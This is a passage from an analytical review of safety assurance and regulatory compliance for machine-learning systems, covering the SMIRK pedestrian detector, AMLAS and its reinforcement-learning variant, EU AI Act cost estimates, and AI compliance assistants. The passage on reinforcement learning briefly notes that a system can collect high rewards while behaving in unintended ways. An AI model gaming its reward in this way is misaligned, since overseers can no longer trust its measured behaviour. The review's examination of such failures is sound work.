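C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result is well below the limit, so Pai sets the requirement at 10% misses per image. A miss rate of about 12.4% would reach the limit. A system can thus fail rarely even if its detector makes frequent errors.

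But consecutive images of the same sign resemble each other. In the extreme case, the detector misses a sign either in all 12 images or in none. It would then overlook 10% of signs, 500 times the limit, while still meeting the per-image requirement. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and concludes that the calculation can be used to set requirements but not to verify them. To verify them, engineers have to test real sequences, and by the 3/*n* rule they would need about 15,000 approaches without an overlooked sign.

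Pai also calculates that measuring the miss rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points requires at least 26,393 independent images. Taking 26,393 frames from a few videos would not meet this minimum, because frames from the same video are not independent.

### Building the case with AMLAS

Numbers need an argument that connects them to a claim of safety. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a method for this, developed at the University of York. It combines a development process with templates for the argument. At the end of each of the six stages, the team fills in a template with its own evidence, and together the results form the safety case for the learned component. Borg and colleagues applied all the stages to SMIRK:

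1. In safety assurance scoping, the team describes the system and its surroundings and decides which safety requirements the learned component must meet. SMIRK's partner organisations identified its two hazards in a joint workshop and assigned both to the detector.
2. In requirements assurance, the team turns these into measurable requirements. Besides the limits on misses, SMIRK's detector may produce no more than one false detection per 1,000 images. It must also locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process at least ten images per second.
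3. In data management, the team specifies the data, justifies the specification and creates separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. SMIRK's published images take up 185 GB.
4. In model learning, the team trains the model, tests it internally and records its design decisions. SMIRK's developers learned that the formula for choosing the best model contains important trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it.
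5. In model verification, the team tests the chosen model on data that had no influence on its training. It can also use mathematical proofs where the methods allow it.
6. In deployment, the team integrates the model, tests the whole system and keeps a log of erroneous behaviour. SMIRK's developers varied the simulated scenarios systematically on a grid. They suggest adding algorithms that search for failures, which could find dangerous cases between the points of the grid.

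A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. AMLAS covers only the learned component. York offers separate guidance for the complete system, called SACE, which has eight stages and applies at a level above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected SMIRK's requirements and data specification, first reading them independently and then comparing their findings. The team used the overlap between the reviewers' lists to estimate how many problems remained. For example, if one reviewer finds ten problems and another finds eight, with four in common, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about six probably remain.

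The SMIRK case is valuable because others can examine every step, which companies rarely allow. It is weaker evidence that AMLAS leads to approval, because Borg and colleagues had the safety case evaluated in workshops and by academic reviewers, not by an approval authority. They also left out deliberate attacks, and none of SMIRK's numerical requirements limits the share of encounters in which the detector misses a pedestrian altogether.

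### AMLAS for systems that learn by trial and error

AMLAS assumes that engineers train a model on a fixed dataset, but a reinforcement learning system generates its own data as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the six AMLAS stages to reinforcement learning. The biggest change is in the third stage, where plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three datasets. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers are not allowed to see it while they work. In this method, engineers also examine whole sequences of actions, because a system can collect high rewards while behaving in unintended ways.

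The researchers demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The verifiers ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 that started close to the obstacle.

| Result | Internal test (1,000 trials) | Random start (500) | Start near obstacle (250) |
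|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the researchers recommend returning to the third stage. These failures support their decision to have independent verifiers test difficult situations, because an average over random trials can hide failures in those situations.

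The results are less conclusive than this verdict suggests. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59%, just below the requirement, would score 60.2% or higher in more than one in five series of 1,000 trials. A vehicle that exactly meets the requirement would score 57.6% or lower in about the same share of 250-trial series. The requirement on unsafe zones also applies to each mission, but the researchers report an average. Many missions could exceed 20 steps while the average stays at 15.5, so even the general tests do not prove compliance. The method ensures that tests are planned and documented, but the team still has to check whether the results support the claim.

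### Arguments too large to check

Safety cases can overwhelm the people who assess them. Nair and colleagues report that the volume and complexity of badly structured evidence can obscure the argument it supports. A commercial system would need evidence for many more components, weather conditions and types of road user than SMIRK does.

More evidence also means more places where an error could go unnoticed. If each of AMLAS's 34 items had a 2% chance of containing a serious, undetected flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance of at least one such flaw would be about 50%.

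Published safety analyses do contain such errors. Pai corrected an earlier assessment of the aircraft braking system that had treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, although a warning can also fail to appear when all the equipment is running. In the paper by Imrie and colleagues, two formulas for the mathematical check mix up the codes for reaching the destination and for a collision. As written, they require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the calculation itself was correct, but an assessor checking hundreds of such formulas could easily miss a mistake that mattered.

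A well-organised case lets an assessor follow the main claims first and then examine the evidence behind the most doubtful ones. This is better than leaving evidence out, which would make the case shorter but might make it incomplete. AMLAS supports this organisation with diagrams that link claims, arguments and evidence. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose reference cases, which engineers in different industries could use as templates. An assessor who already knows the structure can concentrate on what is different about the product.

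One risk of templates is that a team can fill in every box without checking whether the argument fits its system. SMIRK's argument, for example, assumes that a driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian. If a team copied this argument for a driverless shuttle, its safety case would contain a false assumption.

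## Cost, expertise and organisation

Templates are attractive despite this risk because safety cases take a lot of skilled labour to write. Kosenkov and colleagues use "resource intensity" for the money, time and labour required, and "complexity" for the intricacy of the rules and the software.

Complexity is one cause of high costs, because engineers need more hours to read a law whose exceptions refer to other clauses and to check their reading. But each challenge can occur without the other. UN Regulation No. 152 requires braking tests with a child-sized dummy at three speeds, which is easy to understand but takes a test track, a car and a crew. A rich carmaker can buy all the legal advice it wants and still misread a complicated exception. More money solves resource intensity, but complexity remains until somebody simplifies the rules or the system.

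### What the money goes on

The table divides the cost of getting the pedestrian detector approved into six parts. The last column gives an estimate of what the company would pay to get a second product approved under the same rules.

| Part | Example | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rules | Finding out which provisions and standards apply | Much less |
| Expert advice | Asking a lawyer what "unreasonable risk" requires | Less |
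| Extra engineering | Building the safety cage, collecting images, running more tests | Nearly as much |
| Documentation | Writing the safety case and linking requirements to tests | Less, with templates |
| Assessment fees | Paying the technical service for its audit and tests | As much |
| Delay | Paying staff and losing sales while waiting for approval | As much |

The cost of delay is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on an invoice. If a development team costs €100,000 a month and has no other useful work while it waits, a three-month wait for an assessor costs €300,000, plus any lost sales.

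### Where the cost figures come from

Healthcare and avionics are among the most studied industries in the mapping study, with 71 and 38 publications, but its researchers found hardly any assessments of cost. The only example they name is *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020), a paper on aircraft software. An earlier review by Kempe and Massey had found no concrete figures. The mapping study therefore gives no typical time or cost for certifying a medical device, and no figure for the effort DO-178C adds.

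Cost estimates for the EU AI Act are better known, and most come from one study. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, conducted it with two partners for the European Commission in late 2020, before the Commission had proposed the law. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation used the study's numbers to warn of much higher costs, and put the cost for a small firm at up to €400,000. The original researchers objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). A separate study of small and medium-sized firms, summarised by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, modelled the costs in several ways.

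| Estimate | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of AI investment | High-risk systems at a company that meets none of the requirements yet | CEPS and partners |
| €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year | A completely new quality management system | CEPS and partners |
| Up to €400,000 | A small firm with one high-risk product | Mueller, probably by adding €330,000 and €71,400 |
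| €31 billion over five years | The whole EU economy | Mueller, probably by applying the 17% to all AI investment |
| About €4 million | A modelled small or medium-sized firm | Calculation from the value of the AI market |
| €301,200 | The same firm | Calculation from software development and compliance work |

The €31 billion is the least credible of these figures. The Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed make up 10% of AI systems. On that assumption the cost falls to about €3 billion, and further if companies already do some of the required work. CEPS was defending its own study, but it is right about the scope of the law. The 10% is a guess, and the Commission expected between 5% and 15%.

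The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of quality management systems. Commission staff left it out of the official impact assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Mueller included the full cost, and which approach is right depends on the company. A medical device maker must already have a quality management system under device law and would only need to extend it, while a software start-up new to the field would have to build one.

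All these figures are forecasts. Since the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, there is little actual spending to compare them with. The estimators also could not know what the quality management standard EN 18286 would contain, because it appeared more than five years after their estimates.

These cost estimates are still quoted, often without their conditions. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, cite a cost of up to 17% of an AI system's total expense, and up to €400,000 for some types of system, but do not mention that the 17% assumes a company starting from nothing. The figures also do not apply to a pedestrian detector in a car.

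### Does compliance burden small firms most?

Fixed costs put small firms at a disadvantage. A company that spends €330,000 on a quality management system for a single product has to recover all of it from that product, while a company with ten products needs only €33,000 from each. Mueller calculates that €400,000 would take about 40% of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million. For a company with a hundred times those profits, it would take 0.4%.

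Direct evidence is thinner, as only a few of the mapped studies discuss costs for small and medium-sized firms specifically. Wang and Groth (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU, some of whom had built their own compliance tools and noted that only large organisations can afford to. But 12 of the 14 worked for organisations with more than 1,000 people, and only one for a company with fewer than 100, so they were mostly describing a difficulty that their own organisations did not face.

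The usual reply is that small firms can share the fixed costs. A standards committee can interpret a law once for a whole industry, and a published template saves each company from designing its own. The study of small and medium-sized firms estimated that shared European innovation hubs and test facilities would cut the modelled cost by 24%, from €301,200 to €229,444. This is also a forecast, and if the hubs are publicly funded, taxpayers bear part of the cost instead.

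Sharing compliance material helps most with costs that are lower for a company's second product, such as reading the rules. It does little to reduce the cost of testing the product itself. A small supplier can download SMIRK's safety case for free, but it still has to collect its own images and pay for its own braking tests. The claim that small firms suffer most is therefore convincing for a newcomer with one product, but weaker for a small company that already works under device or aviation rules and has paid many of the fixed costs.

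### Too few people who know all three fields

Approving the pedestrian detector takes at least three kinds of expertise. A lawyer knows which rules are binding, a safety engineer knows how a missed pedestrian leads to an accident, and a machine learning engineer knows why the network misses people. Few people have all three, and many of the mapped studies report a lack of expertise. The shortage also affects assessors. Kosenkov and colleagues note that outside reviewers and regulators need technical knowledge to verify compliance.

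Hiring one expert from each field fills the gaps in knowledge, but the experts often work in isolation and give conflicting advice. Some studies describe a "semantic gap", in which people use different representations of the same thing and mean different things by them.

Lawyers and engineers may, for example, mean different things by "accuracy". Under the GDPR, it means that the records about a person are correct and that errors can be put right, while a machine learning engineer usually means the share of correct outputs. If a lawyer asks whether a hospital's tumour detector is accurate, the engineer may say that it is 94% accurate without having checked whether the scans belong to the right patients.

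Engineers can also misunderstand each other over the word "validation". In machine learning, a validation set often means data for comparing versions of a model during development. To a safety engineer, validation means checking that the finished system is fit for its purpose. A safety engineer who reads that a machine learning team "validated" its detector on 10,000 images may mistake a development score for evidence of safety.

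Researchers rarely bring software engineers and legal experts together. Only 38 of the 280 mapped studies (13.6%) considered involving both in developing, applying or validating their methods. This figure overstates actual involvement because it includes studies that only mention it or plan it for the future. Legal experts here include privacy officers and regulators.

Contact with users and application specialists is especially important for AI because these people help check its quality. For example, engineers can measure how often a tumour detector agrees with its training labels, but they need doctors to judge whether the labels are right. This may be why the AI studies report trouble between experts far more often than the safety studies do.

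### Detective work on data

Wang and Groth's interviews, held between April and December 2025, show how divided knowledge affects daily work. The interviews covered data quality in machine learning generally, and most participants worked in banking, auditing and other office-based fields. None of the listed jobs involves building cars, aircraft or robots, and the closest to medical device work is research on models that predict disease.

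Data usually pass through several teams before they reach a model. One participant said the first teams don't always know what matters for the model, so they cannot tell which errors to look for. Another said reconstructing a dataset's whole history would mean chasing "five different teams and seven different tools". Documents in different places also described the same data inconsistently.

Version control software, which stores each change to code or data, helped only partly, because it did not record the reasons for the changes. Adding one new data source could change the legal basis for using the data or how long the company may keep them, and the tools gave no warning. A data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year writing a 200-page report that explained the technical work in plain language. These compliance burdens come from poor record-keeping as much as from the law, because a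 team that wrote down its reasons at the time would have less to reconstruct.

The participants also faced pressure to use doubtful data. When the researchers described a promising dataset of unclear origin, several participants said they would block it until they knew how it had been collected. Others admitted that they sometimes put deadlines ahead of such concerns, and one would run experiments with the dataset "just to see if it helps". A carmaker could be similarly tempted by a cheap collection of street images of unclear origin.

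The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts and at industry events, and they could not inspect any company's systems. The interviews therefore show that these problems exist, but not how common they are.

### Unclear responsibility and compliance on paper

A company can often solve organisational challenges such as unclear responsibility by giving a named person the task and the time to do it. Enforcement challenges such as compliance only on paper can persist even then, because that person may sign the form without doing the check.

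One of Wang and Groth's participants described a case of unclear responsibility in which the technical team thought the legal department was reviewing certain procedures, while the legal department thought the technical team controlled them. Neither had cause to worry until a release or an audit approached. Some companies relied on informal "compliance champions" to translate between the two departments, but these people had heavy workloads.

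Misunderstandings can occur even when compliance work is formally divided. At Ericsson, product managers select the compliance requirements for a release, system managers identify the affected parts of the product, developers implement the requirements, and a verification unit checks the result. Usman and colleagues found that these units sometimes interpreted the same requirement differently. Because verification comes at the end, these disagreements can surface after the software is finished, when it is expensive to change. The practitioners proposed agreeing on a shared interpretation for their product, which would take a few meetings and could prevent some of this rework.

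Compliance can exist only on paper even after a genuine review, if the system later changes. A compliance specialist told Wang and Groth that teams treated legal approval of the first design as permission to "do whatever we want" until the next major review. If a team did this with a pedestrian detector, the approval on file would be for a model the car no longer used. Naming the exact model version in each approval would at least make the mismatch visible.

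Other teams fill in the forms without asking whether the measures work. Kosenkov and colleagues report this "tick box" approach in two studies, one of them on algorithmic trading at British investment firms. They also found engineers who deliberately ignored privacy practices they recognised as important. One study warns of the opposite problem, "compliance over-engineering", where a team does far more than the rule requires. Box-ticking and over-engineering can both happen when people don't understand a rule's purpose and so cannot judge how much work is enough.

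### AI assistants for drone and medical device approval

Tools that derive requirements from laws help at the start of a project, while other AI assistants are meant to reduce the work of approval. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi (2026) tested one for drones. The assistant searches EASA texts for passages relevant to a question, then uses a language model to write an answer from those passages and cite them. A human remains responsible for the decision.

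For the first test, the researchers chose five passages and asked about each in its own terms, with synonyms, and in completely different words. The search always put the right passage first when the question used the passage's own terms, but it found the passage for only 75% of the completely reworded questions. Even when the search worked perfectly, the retrieved text fully supported only half of the answers.

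In the second test, the assistant classified five planned drone operations. It ran ten times on each, and its most frequent answer counted as the result. Overall accuracy was 81.8%, but accuracy on the likely route to approval was only 66.6%. This is a serious weakness because the route determines which documents a company has to prepare. A company that wrongly relies on a standard scenario may have to start again with a full risk assessment.

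However, the published percentages do not fit the described tests. With five operations, accuracy for each type of answer can only be a multiple of 20%, so 66.6% is impossible, as is 75% on five questions. Even if the percentages were right, the sample would be too small to show how well the assistant works, and the researchers did not measure how much time it saved.

*Standard Applicability Judgment and Cross-jurisdictional Reasoning* (Han, Ceross and Bergmann, 2025) presents an assistant that identifies the Chinese and American standards relevant to a medical device. It searches a database of about 3,900 entries, then labels each candidate standard as mandatory, recommended or not applicable. On 105 real device descriptions, it correctly labelled 71% of the relevant standards, compared with 14% for GPT-3.5 without the database.

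For 87% of the devices, at least one correct standard appeared among the first five suggestions. This test is lenient because a device usually has to meet several standards, and missing one can delay approval. The paper also mentions a fallback routine, intended for consistency tests, that uses the correct labels during evaluation. If the routine ran during the main test, the scores are too high.

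The assistant's instructions also contain a legal mistake, because they treat words such as "shall" as a sign that a standard is mandatory. Voluntary standards also use "shall" for requirements that apply only to companies that choose to follow them. The law determines whether a company has to follow a standard, so the assistant could mistake a strict standard for a binding one.

Both assistants used language models much weaker than the best available at the end of 2026, so newer models would probably score higher. Companies would still have to check the answers before relying on them in an application.

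### Why the tools must explain their output

This checking can use up the time that a tool saves. Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, interviewed ten requirements engineers from industries including aerospace, cars and medical devices. The tools in the study turned written requirements into design diagrams rather than assisting with approval, but the diagrams had to satisfy the same kinds of safety rules. Seven participants used such tools and three had stopped.

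The tools produced first drafts in minutes, where some tasks had taken days or weeks. But nine participants complained that the tools did not explain their output. In one case, a diagram left out interactions between a car's brakes and its central controller, and the tool gave no warning. One engineer's team therefore checked every diagram by hand against rules such as ISO 26262, and some participants spent weeks reviewing doubtful parts. Another participant's team could not explain AI-generated diagrams, so it did not show them to outsiders.

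Explanations can determine whether an assistant saves an engineer time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an engineer needs six hours to write a summary of the rules for a new drone, and an assistant produces one with 20 statements almost immediately. If the engineer needs 20 minutes to find the source of each statement, checking takes six hours and 40 minutes, longer than writing the summary. If each statement links to the exact passage and takes five minutes to check, the total falls to one hour and 40 minutes.

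The participants wanted source links, reasons for design decisions, better handling of specialist terms, and checks against the applicable rules. Source links would not have revealed the missing brake interactions, because an omission has no source to link to. To find omissions, the engineer also has to check that each original requirement appears in the result. A tool could help by listing the requirements it did not use.

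Marino and Lane argue that manual compliance cannot keep up with large AI systems that change constantly. They propose replacing most human checking with two connected programs: an "Inspector" that continuously assesses whether a system complies, and a "Mechanic" that repairs the code, data, model or documents when it does not. Their paper sets out design goals and a way to test such programs, but does not present a working system.

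The researchers recognise that the worst error would be to declare a non-compliant system compliant, because the Mechanic would then not correct it. Automatic checks suit problems such as missing records or outdated documents. For an emergency brake, the Mechanic could retrain the detector overnight, but somebody would still have to test the car on a track.
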